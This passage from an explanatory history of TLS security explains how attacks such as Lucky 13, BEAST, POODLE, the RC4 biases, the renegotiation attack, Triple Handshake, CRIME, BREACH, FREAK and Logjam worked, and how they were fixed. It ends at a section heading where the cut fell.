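The server replies slightly faster only if the record ends in at least two bytes of valid padding. The attacker therefore has to find the right final two bytes among 65,536 combinations, and can then recover the remaining bytes one at a time. If the header had been 12 bytes instead of 13, the server would also have replied faster when the record ended in 00, and the attacker could have started by searching only 256 values for the final byte.

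One run of the hash core takes less than a microsecond, so AlFardan and Paterson had to repeat each attempt many times to separate the signal from network noise. They estimated that recovering a block from OpenSSL would take about 8.4 million (2^23) connections and 64 hours, with the attacker on the same local network as the server. They did not run this full attack against TLS, but they did recover one byte when they already knew its neighbour, with a success rate of 93 per cent after 32,768 connections and 100 per cent after 65,536.

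The attack needs even fewer connections against a web browser. After a user logs in, a website gives the browser a cookie, a piece of data that the browser returns with every request. Anyone who steals the cookie can impersonate the user. A malicious script can make the browser send it repeatedly, and AlFardan and Paterson estimated that the attack would then need 8,192 connections per byte of cookie. The attack was most practical against DTLS, a variant of TLS for uses such as voice calls, because DTLS can keep a connection open after an error and an attacker can amplify the timing difference.

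AlFardan and Paterson examined several open-source libraries, and each was vulnerable to Lucky 13, a variant of it, or an older attack. They notified the TLS Working Group's leaders in November 2012, and most of the affected projects released patches between late January and mid-February 2013. On their public page about Lucky 13, they judged that the attack posed no significant danger to ordinary users in its current form, because it needed a determined attacker close to the target.

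Others had already noticed the leak and underestimated it. Alfredo Pironti and colleagues independently found essentially the same timing difference but dismissed it as too small to measure over a network. Adam Langley, a Google engineer, recalls in his blog post *Lucky Thirteen attack on TLS CBC* (ImperialViolet, 2013) that he had described the leak in a comment in the TLS code for the Go programming language. He had not fixed it because OpenSSL leaked just as much.

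In 2011 Paterson, Thomas Ristenpart and Thomas Shrimpton had proved that TLS's use of CBC mode, including the padding, was secure provided that the receiver did not reveal why decryption had failed. Lucky 13 did not contradict the theorem, but it showed that real software did not meet this condition, even when programmers followed the standard's advice.

### Flaws in the fixes

Langley wrote OpenSSL's repair so that the receiver would run the same instructions and read the same memory locations whatever the padding. The length of the padding and MAC can affect only the last six chunks that the MAC hashes, so the new code processes all six every time and uses bit operations to keep only the correct result. It also reads every position where the received MAC might begin, because reading only the correct one would reveal the padding length.

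AlFardan and Paterson tested a draft and still found a timing difference. Langley measured 18,020 processor cycles for a record with a lot of padding and 18,004 for one with little. He traced the difference to a single division, because Intel processors divide smaller numbers faster. He thought the difference was probably too small to exploit, but removed it because programmers had already thought they had solved the problem twice.

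The finished repair added about 500 lines. In *Lucky Microseconds*, Albrecht and Paterson doubted whether many programmers could understand it. The repair also missed a branch of OpenSSL that used the processor's built-in AES instructions, and in 2016 Juraj Somorovsky found that this branch allowed a worse attack.

Amazon tried a simpler repair in s2n, a TLS library it released in June 2015 after three outside security reviews. The library had about 6,000 lines of code, compared with OpenSSL's 70,000. To equalise the work, s2n always fed the same number of bytes to the MAC function. However, the time taken depends on how often the hash core runs, and Albrecht and Paterson found that this could still vary. As a second defence, s2n waited for a random time of up to ten seconds before reporting an error. The delay was always a whole number of microseconds, so the researchers could largely cancel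 it out by looking only at the fraction of a microsecond in each measured time. Amazon's first correction to the MAC code still had a timing flaw.

Similar problems continued for years. In 2018, Ronen, Paterson and Shamir's *Pseudo Constant Time Implementations of TLS Are Only Pseudo Secure* tested s2n, GnuTLS, mbed TLS and wolfSSL, which had all been patched against earlier versions of Lucky 13. The researchers broke each one by running a program on the same physical computer and observing how the library used the processor's cache, its small fast memory. All four libraries also made mistakes when they used a newer hash function, SHA-384. The vulnerable code in s2n had passed formal verification. OpenSSL's long repair resisted the new attacks, and Amazon and wolfSSL decided to adopt its approach.

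The IETF had meanwhile standardised an option to encrypt before computing the MAC, which removes the underlying problem. Ronen and colleagues found that hardly anyone used it, although about 10 per cent of TLS connections still used CBC mode with the MAC computed first.

### BEAST and the predictable starting value

The other gap in Krawczyk's proof concerned the initialization vector, or starting value. In SSL 3.0 and TLS 1.0, each record after the first used the last ciphertext block of the previous record as its starting value, so anyone watching the network knew the next starting value before the sender used it.

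This lets an attacker test a guess about earlier plaintext. Suppose the browser has sent Cᵢ = E(Pᵢ XOR Cᵢ₋₁), and the attacker suspects that Pᵢ is some block G. The attacker sees that the next record will start from the value IV and gets the browser to encrypt this block at the beginning of that record:

G XOR Cᵢ₋₁ XOR IV

CBC mode XORs the block with IV before encrypting it, which cancels the IV already in the block, so the browser sends E(G XOR Cᵢ₋₁). If this equals Cᵢ, the guess G was right; otherwise, the attacker tries another.

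Wei Dai described this weakness in SSH in 2002. Meyer and Schwenk report that Gregory Bard and Bodo Möller later found it independently in TLS, and that Bard outlined in 2006 how a program in the victim's browser might exploit it. TLS 1.1 fixed it that year by giving every record its own unpredictable starting value. Few people considered the flaw in TLS 1.0 urgent, partly because an attacker would normally have to guess all 16 bytes of an AES block at once.

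In September 2011 Thai Duong and Juliano Rizzo demonstrated a way round this with a tool called BEAST. They controlled where the block boundaries fell. A browser's request contains the address of the page followed by other fields, including the cookie. By lengthening the address, an attacker can push the cookie along until only its first character falls into a block whose other characters are predictable:

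`ookie: session=?`

Here the question mark stands for the unknown character, so at most 256 guesses are needed. Suppose the character turns out to be 7. The attacker makes the address one character shorter and has the browser send the request again, which gives the block

`okie: session=7?`

The next character is now the only unknown. At this rate, a 16-character cookie takes about 2,000 guesses on average, or fewer if the site uses only letters and digits.

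BEAST was hard to carry out. The attacker had to watch the victim's network traffic and run code in the victim's browser, for instance by luring the victim to a malicious page. That code had to insert a chosen block into a connection already open to the target site, immediately after the attacker had seen the previous ciphertext block. A browser rule called the same-origin policy normally prevents a page from one site from interfering in this way with connections to another. Duong and Rizzo used a flaw in the Java browser plug-in to get round this rule, and could then decrypt a PayPal login cookie.

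Browser makers could have moved to TLS 1.1, but most servers did not yet support it. Möller had devised a repair years earlier that worked with TLS 1.0, in which the sender puts an empty record before each real one. The empty record still contains an encrypted MAC, which the attacker cannot predict, and its last ciphertext block becomes the starting value for the real record. The attacker sees that value too late to choose a block to match it. OpenSSL adopted this repair, but some versions of Internet Explorer mishandled empty records, so many applications switched it off.

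After BEAST, browsers adopted a variant that put the first byte of the data in its own record and the rest in the next. The attacker knows the starting value of the first record but controls only one byte in it, and cannot predict the starting value of the second. This record splitting needed no changes to the protocol and worked with most servers. Most browsers had it within months, though Apple did not enable it by default in Safari until late 2013.

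### POODLE and the return to SSL 3.0

Carefully written software could still use CBC mode safely after BEAST and Lucky 13. POODLE, which Möller, Duong and Krzysztof Kotowicz of Google published in October 2014, exploited a flaw in SSL 3.0 that programmers could not fix without breaking the protocol's rules.

In SSL 3.0, the last padding byte gives the number of other padding bytes, which can have any value. The MAC does not cover those other bytes, so the receiver cannot tell whether someone has changed them. Möller had warned in 2004 that attacks become even simpler if the receiver does not check the padding, and AlFardan and Paterson had noted in 2013 that SSL's loose padding format was potentially vulnerable.

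Like BEAST, POODLE uses a script in the victim's browser to send requests and adjust their length. With AES, the attack works as follows:

1. The script chooses the length of the request so that the padding fills the whole of the last block, Cₙ. The last byte of that block must then be 15. The script also arranges for the unknown cookie character to be the last byte of an earlier block, Cᵢ.
2. The attacker intercepts the request and replaces Cₙ with a copy of Cᵢ.
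3. The server decrypts the final block to D(Cᵢ) XOR Cₙ₋₁. If the last byte happens to be 15, the server discards the block as padding. The real message and its MAC are intact, so the server accepts the request. Any other value makes the server look for the MAC in the wrong place, and it rejects the request.

The server accepts about one altered request in 256. When it does, the last byte of D(Cᵢ) XOR Cₙ₋₁ must be 15. The cookie character is the last byte of D(Cᵢ) XOR Cᵢ₋₁, so the attacker can calculate it from the last bytes of two ciphertext blocks:

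last byte of Pᵢ = 15 XOR last byte of Cₙ₋₁ XOR last byte of Cᵢ₋₁

A rejected request ends the connection, but the browser opens another with new keys, which gives the attacker another one-in-256 chance. Once a request is accepted, the script shifts the text by one character and starts on the next. The attack needs about 256 requests per character and no precise timing, compared with the 8,192 connections that Lucky 13 needed under similar conditions. Unlike BEAST, it does not have to bypass the same-origin policy, because the script only has to make the browser send ordinary requests.

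By 2014 almost all browsers and servers supported TLS, but they kept SSL 3.0 for old equipment. Some faulty servers dropped the connection when a browser offered a version they did not recognise, so browsers retried failed handshakes with an older version. An attacker could block each attempt until the browser offered only SSL 3.0. The Finished messages did not reveal the downgrade, because they protect only a single handshake, and the last handshake was a genuine SSL 3.0 handshake.

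Google's researchers proposed that a browser add a special value to its list of cipher suites whenever it retries with an older version. A server that supports a newer version then detects that something has gone wrong and refuses the connection. The attacker cannot remove the value, because the Finished messages cover the list. Kocher had used a similar signal in 1996 to stop attackers from forcing browsers back to SSL 2.0.

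The signal helps only if both sides support it, and it does not protect connections to servers that support only SSL 3.0. Browser makers therefore began to disable SSL 3.0 within weeks, and the IETF prohibited it in June 2015. In December 2014 Langley reported that some network equipment from F5 and A10 Networks was vulnerable to POODLE even under TLS. TLS requires receivers to check every padding byte, but the programmers had left out the check.

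Operators who wanted to keep SSL 3.0 could have avoided POODLE by allowing only RC4, which uses no padding, but researchers had already broken RC4.

### From BEAST to RC4

Server operators had faced a similar choice in 2011. Record splitting protected a connection from BEAST only if the user's browser had the update. Operators could not install it for visitors, but they could choose the cipher. RC4 does not use blocks or starting values, nearly every browser supported it, and it was the only common alternative to CBC mode in TLS 1.0. Authenticated encryption required TLS 1.2, which only 11.4 per cent of 200,000 surveyed websites supported as late as January 2013, according to AlFardan and Paterson. Many operators moved RC4 to the top of their servers' cipher lists.

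Lucky 13 seemed to give operators another reason to prefer RC4. Langley pointed out that doing so would solve the problem on the server, but he urged operators to install the patches, because otherwise everyone would depend on a single cipher. AlFardan and Paterson advised against RC4 except as a temporary measure, because its keystream was not quite random.

Cryptographers had known this for more than a decade. In 2001 Itsik Mantin and Adi Shamir showed that the second byte of RC4's keystream is 0 about once in 128 times, twice as often as it would be in a random keystream. Encrypting a message byte with a keystream byte of 0 leaves it unchanged. Suppose a browser sends the same secret byte in second position over 256,000 connections, each with a new key. Most values of the encrypted byte will appear about 1,000 times, but the secret byte's own value will appear about 2,000 times, so an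 eavesdropper can identify it by counting how often each value appears.

In March 2013, five weeks after Lucky 13 became public, AlFardan and Paterson, together with Daniel Bernstein, Bertram Poettering and Jacob Schuldt, announced attacks on RC4 in TLS. They had measured the biases in each of the first 256 bytes of the keystream. With about four billion encryptions of the same message under different keys, they could recover nearly all of its first 256 bytes. Cookies often come after those bytes in a request, so a second attack used slight biases in pairs of neighbouring bytes, which recur throughout the keystream. It needed about 14 billion encryptions of a cookie to recover it reliably.

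These quantities were too large for most attackers, and RC4 remained in wide use. The IETF prohibited it in TLS in February 2015, but around then it still protected roughly 30 per cent of TLS traffic. Christina Garman, Paterson and van der Merwe then attacked passwords encrypted with RC4. People choose some passwords far more often than others, and a website usually allows several attempts to log in. The researchers combined this information with RC4's biases and recovered passwords with good success rates from about 67 million encryptions.

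Later in 2015 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens of KU Leuven in Belgium recovered a cookie from about 1.2 billion encryptions, with a success rate of 94 per cent. They placed known text around the cookie to exploit further biases, produced a list of likely values and tried them on the website. A script in the victim's browser could generate enough traffic in 75 hours. Browser makers removed RC4 in 2016.

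Switching to RC4 was defensible in 2011 because it avoided a demonstrated attack, though it relied on a cipher with a weakness that nobody had yet exploited in TLS. The choice became harder to defend as browsers adopted record splitting. A server's preference for RC4 then protected only visitors with outdated browsers and exposed everyone else to the cipher's biases. Patching the server is enough to stop a padding-oracle attack, as it is for Bleichenbacher's attack, but disabling RC4 does not protect traffic that has already been recorded. An attacker with enough of that traffic can still analyse it, although a stolen cookie may have expired by then.

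CBC mode was hard to implement safely and RC4 was broken, so operators had a strong reason to adopt TLS 1.2 and AES-GCM, an authenticated encryption method. Ronen and colleagues reported that AES-GCM protected more than 80 per cent of TLS connections by April 2018. TLS 1.2 had by then supported it for about ten years.

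## 2009 to 2014: attacks on renegotiation, compression and resumption

Another group of attacks exploited three optional features of TLS and worked whatever cipher the two sides chose, including AES-GCM. Renegotiation lets the two sides run a new handshake on an open connection, resumption lets them reuse the secret from an earlier session, and compression shortens data before encryption. Each feature seemed safe on its own, but researchers found attacks that combined the features with each other or with the way websites work.

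### The renegotiation attack

A server can ask for renegotiation when it needs something the first handshake did not provide. The Apache web server, for example, could ask for a client certificate, which identifies the user, only when the browser requested a protected page, and let anyone browse the rest of the site. The new handshake travels inside the existing encrypted connection, and both sides then switch to new keys.

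Marsh Ray of the company PhoneFactor discovered that nothing tied the new handshake to the old one, and the flaw became public in November 2009. Rescorla, Ray and colleagues (2010), in *Transport Layer Security (TLS) Renegotiation Indication Extension*, describe how an attacker could exploit this. Suppose a user who is logged in to a bank's website opens a new connection to it:

1. The browser sends its ClientHello. The attacker, who controls the network, intercepts the message and holds it back.
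2. The attacker opens a separate TLS connection to the bank, completes a handshake and sends the beginning of a request, such as an order to transfer money.
3. The attacker forwards the browser's ClientHello through this encrypted connection and relays the rest of the handshake in both directions. The bank's server handles it as a renegotiation, while the browser handles it as the first handshake of a new connection.
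4. The browser and server now share keys that the attacker does not know. The browser sends its own request, which includes the user's login cookie. The server joins this text to the attacker's unfinished request and treats the transfer as the user's order.

The attack works even though the attacker cannot read what the browser sends in step 4. The Finished messages match because the browser and server have seen the same messages in the handshake they share, and those messages contain nothing about what came before. On an email server, an attacker could instead begin a command that stores text somewhere the attacker can read it, and the victim's password might then be stored there.

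Bortzmeyer (2010), in *RFC 5746*, pointed out that this flaw was in the protocol, whereas most security flaws affect a single implementation. The repair was an extension that added a field to the two hello messages. The field is empty in the first handshake on a connection, and in a renegotiation it must contain the values from the previous handshake's Finished messages. The browser in step 3 sends an empty field because it is starting a new connection, but the server requires the value from its handshake with the attacker, so it ends the connection. The attacker cannot get around this by filling in the field, because the browser and server would then have different records of the handshake and their Finished messages would not match.

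The IETF had approved the extension by early January 2010, about two months after the flaw became public, but deploying it was harder. A browser could not detect the attack, because it saw only an ordinary handshake. It could refuse to connect to any server without the extension, but that would cut off many servers that never renegotiated and were in no danger. Rescorla and colleagues acknowledged that no browser policy could guarantee both security and full compatibility during the transition. Servers could protect themselves more easily, by refusing to renegotiate with browsers that lacked the extension.

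### Triple Handshake

The extension tied each handshake to the one before it on the same connection, but it did not tie a resumed session to the handshake that had created it. When a browser resumes a session, both sides combine the master secret they stored earlier with new random numbers to make new keys, and exchange Finished messages. They skip the certificates and the public-key operations, which saves time. A resumed handshake therefore proves only that the two sides have the same master secret. That is enough if sessions with different participants never share a master secret.

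In March 2014, Bhargavan, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, in *Triple Handshakes and Cookie Cutters*, showed how a malicious server could create two sessions with the same master secret. The attack requires a user to visit that server and to identify themselves there with the same client certificate that they use at, say, their bank. It takes three handshakes:

1. **Full handshake.** The browser connects to the malicious server, which connects to the bank. The malicious server passes the random numbers along but gives the browser its own certificate. With RSA key transport, the browser encrypts a secret with the malicious server's public key. The malicious server decrypts it, encrypts it again with the bank's public key and sends it on. Both connections now use the same secret and random numbers, and therefore have the same master secret. Their Finished messages still differ, because the certificates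 differ.
2. **Resumption.** The browser later reconnects to the malicious server and resumes the session. The malicious server opens a new connection to the bank and forwards every message unchanged. A resumed handshake contains no certificates, so the Finished messages are now identical on both connections.
3. **Renegotiation.** The malicious server asks the bank for a protected page. The bank requests a client certificate, and the malicious server forwards the new handshake unchanged between bank and browser. The 2010 extension compares the previous Finished values. These match, so both sides accept.

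The malicious server does not have the new keys. But as in Ray's attack, the bank may attribute to the user whatever the malicious server sent before the renegotiation.

Diffie–Hellman did not prevent the first step, because TLS let a server choose the numbers for the exchange. Suppose the bank uses the numbers from the earlier example, with the prime 23 and the base 5, and sends 17. The malicious server can give the browser 17 × 16 = 272 in place of the prime, and send 17 as its own contribution. Dividing 17² = 289 by 272 leaves the remainder 17, and so does dividing any higher power of 17. The browser therefore gets 17 whatever secret number it picks. The malicious server then sends 5 to the bank as the browser's contribution. The bank raises 5 to its secret power, 7, divides by 23, and also gets the remainder 17. A browser could have prevented this by checking that it had received a prime,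 but no mainstream implementation made a full check, because programmers considered it too slow.

The practical danger was limited. Bhargavan and colleagues noted that few servers used renegotiation to request client certificates, although some banks, certificate authorities and private-network services did. The attack also required the browser to accept a change in the server's certificate mid-connection, which the vast majority of the programs they tested did without warning. Several browser makers responded by forbidding such changes, and Apple included a fix in a security update that *Attack of the Week* (2014) covered that April.

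Forbidding certificate changes protected web browsing but left the duplicate master secrets in place. The researchers used them to defeat PEAP, a login protocol for wireless networks, and Channel ID, a Google scheme that made stolen cookies useless in another browser. Both relied on values that TLS was supposed to make unique to a connection. Langley wrote on ImperialViolet (2014) that the TLS handshake "hashes in too little information, and always has".

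The lasting repair changed how TLS computes the master secret. The old and new formulas, in which PRF is the function that TLS uses to derive keys, are:

old: master secret = PRF(shared secret, "master secret", client random + server random)

new: master secret = PRF(shared secret, "extended master secret", session hash)

The session hash is a digest of all the handshake messages from the ClientHello to the client's key-exchange message, including the certificates. If the malicious server substitutes its own certificate in the first handshake, its connections to the browser and the bank get different master secrets. When it later forwards the resumption handshake, the browser and the bank reject each other's Finished messages. Bhargavan, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2015) noted in *Transport Layer Security (TLS) Session Hash and Extended Master Secret Extension* that SSH already mixed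 a hash of its key-exchange messages into its keys. As usual, both sides had to support the change. Software could still accept the old formula for compatibility, but it was supposed to disable renegotiation if it resumed a session that used that formula.

TLS 1.2 needs both the 2010 extension and the session hash. The session hash alone would not have stopped Ray's attack, which did not need two equal master secrets. The 2010 extension did what its designers intended, but it depended on Finished messages being unique, and resumption made that assumption false.

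### Why the proofs missed it

By 2014 cryptographers had published several proofs that the TLS handshake was secure. According to Bhargavan and colleagues, most of these proofs ignored both resumption and renegotiation. One proof included resumption but not renegotiation, and another included renegotiation but not resumption. The Triple Handshake attack requires both on the same connection, so it could not occur in any of the models these proofs used.

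The one exception was a 2013 proof that covered both features for miTLS, an implementation of TLS written so that a computer could check its security. The proof guaranteed that miTLS would report a new handshake accurately to the application, such as a browser, but left the application to decide what to do if the other party had changed. Mainstream TLS libraries often made such a change hard to notice, and most applications ignored it. Four of the five researchers who discovered Triple Handshake had worked on the miTLS proof.

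Modelling one type of handshake at a time therefore explains most, but not all, of the failure. The miTLS proof had a broad enough model, but it established a weaker property than applications relied on. When researchers later modelled resumption and renegotiation together in ProVerif, a program that searches for attacks on protocols, it reconstructed the Triple Handshake attack automatically.

### CRIME and the length of a message

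Compression caused a different kind of failure by revealing secrets through the length of a message. DEFLATE, the usual method on the internet, replaces repeated text with a reference to an earlier copy. It can shorten "Google is so googley" by replacing the second "oogle" with an instruction to go back 13 characters and copy five. Software has to compress data before encrypting it, because well-encrypted data contains no repetition. TLS does not hide the length of the result, so an eavesdropper can see how well the data compressed.

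In September 2001, the cryptographer John Kelsey described how compression can leak a secret, in a mailing list message titled *Compression side channel* (Kelsey, 2001). He considered an attacker who can add text to a message that contains a secret. The message compresses better if the added text resembles the secret. Kelsey had used this to extract 16-digit and 32-digit PINs with a few thousand chosen texts. The right PIN was among the top 20 candidates 60 to 70 per cent of the time.

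Kelsey thought most of these attacks were academic, and Wayner (2001) doubted that attackers would often get the chance to try them. Danisch (2001), in *Compression side channel*, replied that the mistake was to compress a secret together with text chosen by an attacker, and suggested compressing them separately. Kelsey published a full paper in 2002. According to *Protecting encrypted cookies from compression side-channel attacks* (Alawatugoda, Stebila and Boyd, 2014), it stressed that the leak comes from the compression algorithm and not from any particular implementation. Unlike a padding oracle, the leak could not be removed by writing more careful code.

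The web later provided the opportunity that Wayner had doubted. In September 2012 Duong and Rizzo presented an attack called CRIME. Like BEAST, it uses a script in the victim's browser to send requests that contain the user's cookie. *The CRIME attack* (Duong and Rizzo, 2012) gives the example of a Twitter cookie that reads `twid=secret`. The attacker knows the name `twid` but not the value, and puts guesses into the address of each request. The compressor writes out the guess in full, then replaces the matching part of the cookie with a reference to the guess and writes out the rest.

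| Guess in the address | Part of the cookie replaced | Rest of the cookie | Characters written out |
|---|---|---|---|
| `twid=a` | `twid=` | `secret` | 6 + 6 = 12 |
| `twid=s` | `twid=s` | `ecret` | 6 + 5 = 11 |
| `twid=sa` | `twid=s` | `ecret` | 7 + 5 = 12 |
| `twid=se` | `twid=se` | `cret` | 7 + 4 = 11 |

Among guesses of the same length, the right one gives the shortest request. The attacker finds `s` first, then `se`, and so on to the end of the cookie.

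In real requests, a correct guess may not change the length an eavesdropper sees, because it may save less than a byte and the length is visible only in whole bytes. Duong and Rizzo's method for TLS made the address so long that TLS had to split the request into two records, with the first ending just after one unknown character of the cookie. The attacker could compress that record on their own computer with every possible character, and keep the characters that gave the observed length. Duong and Rizzo's best method needed about six requests per character on average. CRIME worked against every version of TLS and every cipher suite.

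A proof about encryption alone could not rule out CRIME. Under the standard definition, encryption is secure if an attacker cannot tell which of two messages of equal length the sender encrypted. A good cipher meets this definition, but combining it with compression does not, because messages of equal length can compress to different lengths, and an attacker can see the difference in the length of the encrypted data.

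Duong and Rizzo warned Google and Mozilla before they presented the attack. In the ImperialViolet post *CRIME* (2012), Langley recalled that he had raised the same worry a year earlier about SPDY, a Google protocol for loading web pages faster, but had never had time to investigate. Chrome and Firefox stopped compressing the part of SPDY requests that contains cookies. Chrome, the only browser that supported TLS compression, disabled that as well. A later version of Chrome restored much of SPDY's compression but handled cookies separately, much as Danisch had suggested in 2001. According to Alawatugoda and colleagues, by December 2014 all major browsers had disabled TLS compression and only 7.2 per cent of websites still had it enabled.

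### BREACH and compression outside TLS

Websites also compress their pages before passing them to TLS for encryption. Duong and Rizzo had warned in their presentation that this might be a bigger problem than TLS compression, but they had not tested an attack. Gluck, Harris and Prado (2013) recall in *BREACH* that the discussion afterwards still essentially concluded that switching off TLS compression had solved the problem.

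Their own attack, BREACH, targets the server's responses. It works if a site compresses a page that contains both a secret and text from the user's request. Pages don't normally contain cookies, but many contain a CSRF token, a secret value that the browser sends back to show that a request came from the site's own page. An attacker who learns the token may be able to forge requests in the user's name.

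Gluck and colleagues demonstrated BREACH on Microsoft's Outlook Web Access, an email service. Its page repeated the address the browser had requested and contained a log-off link with the token, in the form `canary=d634...`. The attacker made the browser request addresses ending in `canary=a`, `canary=b` and so on, and the response compressed better when the guess was `d`. The researchers recovered the whole token about 95 per cent of the time, often in less than 30 seconds.

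The attacker also has to correct for another feature of DEFLATE, which uses shorter codes for common characters. A wrong guess can therefore produce a shorter response than the right one. To cancel this out, the attacker sends each guess twice, once directly after `canary=` and once with filler in between. In an example from the paper, the response lengths are 99 and 100 for `a`, and 98 both times for `b`. The responses for `b` are shorter, but only `a` compresses better next to the known text, so `a` is correct.

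Switching off TLS compression thus left the cause of CRIME in place, since websites still compressed secrets together with text an attacker could choose. The patch was sensible because it stopped a practical attack and few people used the feature. But it was a mistake to regard the general problem as solved, when Kelsey had described it a decade earlier and Duong and Rizzo had just pointed to the next target. The TLS Working Group could not have solved it alone, because TLS has no information about which bytes of a page are secret or which came from an attacker.

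Website operators therefore had to defend their own pages. Gluck and colleagues proposed several defences but knew of no "clean, effective, practical solution". The official American security advisory on BREACH also reported no known practical solution, according to Threatpost (2013).

| Defence | Effect | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off page compression | Stops the attack | Much more data to send |
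| Compress secrets separately | Stops the attack if the site identifies every secret | Changes to web software |
| Mask the secret afresh in every response | Stops an attacker from building up a guess | Doubles the length of the secret |
| Add random padding | Slows the attack slightly | The attacker can average it out |
| Limit the number of requests | Slows the attack | May block legitimate users |

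To mask a secret S, the site picks a new random value P for each response and sends P together with P XOR S. The recipient can combine the two to recover S, but the text in the page changes each time, so an attacker cannot guess S one character at a time. Masking suits tokens better than ordinary private text, such as email addresses, because masked text does not compress. Adding random padding to vary the length of responses is a weak defence, because an attacker can repeat each guess. Averaging the lengths of 100 responses reduces the random variation from the padding to a tenth.

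Separating secrets from the data being compressed need not use much extra bandwidth. Alawatugoda and colleagues tested this on the ten most popular websites by filtering out the values likely to be secret from each page and compressing the rest. Ordinary compression reduced the pages by an average factor of 5.42, and their method by 5.20. They also proved that the method protects the secrets, provided the filter catches all of them. Switching off compression requires no such filter, but few operators have been willing to give up the bandwidth it saves. In 2024 about 88 per cent of websites still compressed their content, although BREACH threatens only those that put a secret and a visitor's input on the same page.

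## 2015 to 2016: attacks through obsolete options left switched on

In 2015 many web servers still supported encryption that vendors had deliberately weakened in the 1990s to comply with American regulations. Others accepted SSL 2.0 or signatures based on a broken hash function. Four attacks published in 2015 and 2016, FREAK, Logjam, DROWN and SLOTH, exploited these obsolete options against connections between modern programs. Operators had seen little danger in the options because up-to-date browsers would not choose them.

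### Export-grade keys

In the early 1990s the US government classed most encryption software as a munition, so companies needed a licence to sell it abroad. *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy* (Diffie and Landau, 2002) describes a 1992 deal between the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, the Department of Commerce and RSA Data Security that gave quick export approval to products with keys of at most 40 bits. The National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996) adds that the public-key part of such a product could use keys of at most 512 bits. The council saw the controls as a way to delay the spread of strong cryptography and give the government influence over commercial products.

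A 1992 personal computer could try every 40-bit key in about a month. The export rules also weakened products sold inside the United States. Diffie and Landau explain that a typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, and that a second, stronger version for the home market was expensive and made it clear to foreign customers that they were getting something worse.

SSL therefore included "export" cipher suites alongside the strong ones. In SSL 3.0 and TLS 1.0, a server using an RSA_EXPORT suite sent the browser a temporary 512-bit RSA key, signed with the stronger key from its certificate. With a DHE_EXPORT suite, the two sides ran a Diffie–Hellman exchange with a prime of at most 512 bits. Researchers first factored a 512-bit RSA key in 1999. The government lifted most of the restrictions in January 2000, and TLS 1.1 dropped the export suites in 2006.

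Browser makers stopped offering export suites, but the libraries still contained the code and many servers still had the suites enabled. Disabling them might shut out some visitors, as with old versions of the protocol. It also seemed to have no benefit, because a server should never use an export suite with a browser that does not offer one.

### FREAK: a key the browser had not requested

Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues (2017), in *A Messy State of the Union*, found the flaw behind FREAK by sending TLS programs correctly formed messages in the wrong order. The standard lists the sequence of messages for each kind of handshake, but programmers must work out how to combine the sequences in one program. The researchers' tool left out a required message, repeated one, or jumped from one kind of handshake to another, then checked whether the program rejected the sequence. Java's server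 code wrongly accepted 46 of 94 such sequences. OpenSSL's client code wrongly accepted only 3 of 83, but one of those mistakes made FREAK possible.

In ordinary RSA key transport the server never sends a temporary key, but OpenSSL and Apple's TLS library accepted one anyway. An attacker in control of the network could exploit this as follows:

1. The browser asks for ordinary RSA. The attacker intercepts the request and asks the server for RSA_EXPORT instead, using the browser's random number.
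2. The server replies with its certificate and a signed 512-bit key.
3. The attacker tells the browser that the server has chosen ordinary RSA, and forwards the certificate and the signed key. The browser should end the connection at this point. Instead it replaces the strong key from the certificate with the weak one.
4. The browser encrypts its secret with the weak key. An attacker who has factored that key can decrypt the secret, forge the Finished message and pose as the server.

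Factoring the key took hours, longer than a browser would wait. But generating RSA keys is slow, so many servers made one temporary key and reused it until they restarted, often for days. The attacker could fetch the key, factor it on rented computers and then attack the site's visitors for as long as the server kept using that key.

Internet-wide scans suggested that more than 25 per cent of HTTPS servers still accepted RSA_EXPORT. The faulty clients included most mobile browsers and a majority of desktop browsers. FREAK was a fault in particular programs, not in TLS. A browser that rejected the unexpected message was safe from FREAK on every site, including those that still had export suites enabled.

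### Logjam: a signature that does not cover the cipher suite

Logjam, published in May 2015, worked against browsers that followed the standard. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019) traces the attack to a gap in the server's signature that Wagner and Schneier had pointed out in 1996. The signature covers the Diffie–Hellman values but not the cipher suite. An export exchange uses the same message format as a normal one, but with a shorter prime.

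1. The browser offers normal Diffie–Hellman. The attacker rewrites the ClientHello so that it offers only DHE_EXPORT.
2. The server accepts, and signs a message with a 512-bit prime.
3. The attacker changes the cipher suite in the ServerHello back to normal Diffie–Hellman and forwards the signed message untouched. The signature is genuine, so the browser takes the short prime for the server's ordinary choice.
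4. The browser sends its own public value. The attacker works out the server's secret exponent, computes the shared secret and forges the Finished message that should have exposed the changes.

TLS 1.3 later closed the gap by making the server sign the whole handshake up to that point.

Step 4 requires the attacker to find the exponent while the browser waits. The best known method, the number field sieve, makes this possible because most of the work depends only on the prime and can be done in advance. The earlier example with the prime 23 and the base 5 shows a simplified version. The attacker first lists powers of 5 that leave small primes as remainders when divided by 23. For instance, 5² leaves 2 and 5¹⁶ leaves 3. Later, a server sends the value 17. This is not a product of primes on the list, but 17 × 5 = 85 leaves the remainder 16, which is 2⁴. Since 2 corresponds to 5², 16 corresponds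 to 5⁸. Dividing out the extra 5 gives 5⁷ for 17, so the server's secret exponent is 7. The same list works against every other server with the same prime and base.

Adrian and colleagues needed a week of computing for a 512-bit prime. The first steps took 18 hours on 2,000 to 3,000 processor cores, and the last took five days on a cluster of 36 machines. After that, they needed about 70 seconds on a single machine to find the exponent for any connection that used that prime. FREAK has no equivalent shortcut, because an attacker has to factor each RSA key separately.

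Seventy seconds was still longer than many browsers would wait, but the attacker could often get around this. Firefox reset its timer whenever it received a TLS warning, so the attacker could keep the connection open indefinitely by sending a stream of warnings. Microsoft's server software reused its exponent for two hours, which gave the attacker time to break one connection and hijack later ones. To save time, some browsers also sent their first request before receiving the server's Finished message, so an attacker could record that request and decrypt it afterwards.

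In March 2015 the researchers scanned 539,000 HTTPS sites among the million most popular domains and found that 8.4 per cent accepted DHE_EXPORT. Programmers had been told that sharing a prime was safe, and generating good primes takes effort, so most of these sites used the same few primes. Of the sites that accepted DHE_EXPORT, 82 per cent used a prime built into many versions of the Apache web server, and another 10 per cent used the default prime of mod_ssl, an Apache add-on. Two weeks of computing on these two primes therefore exposed more than 7 per cent of the HTTPS sites scanned.

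### What a state might decrypt

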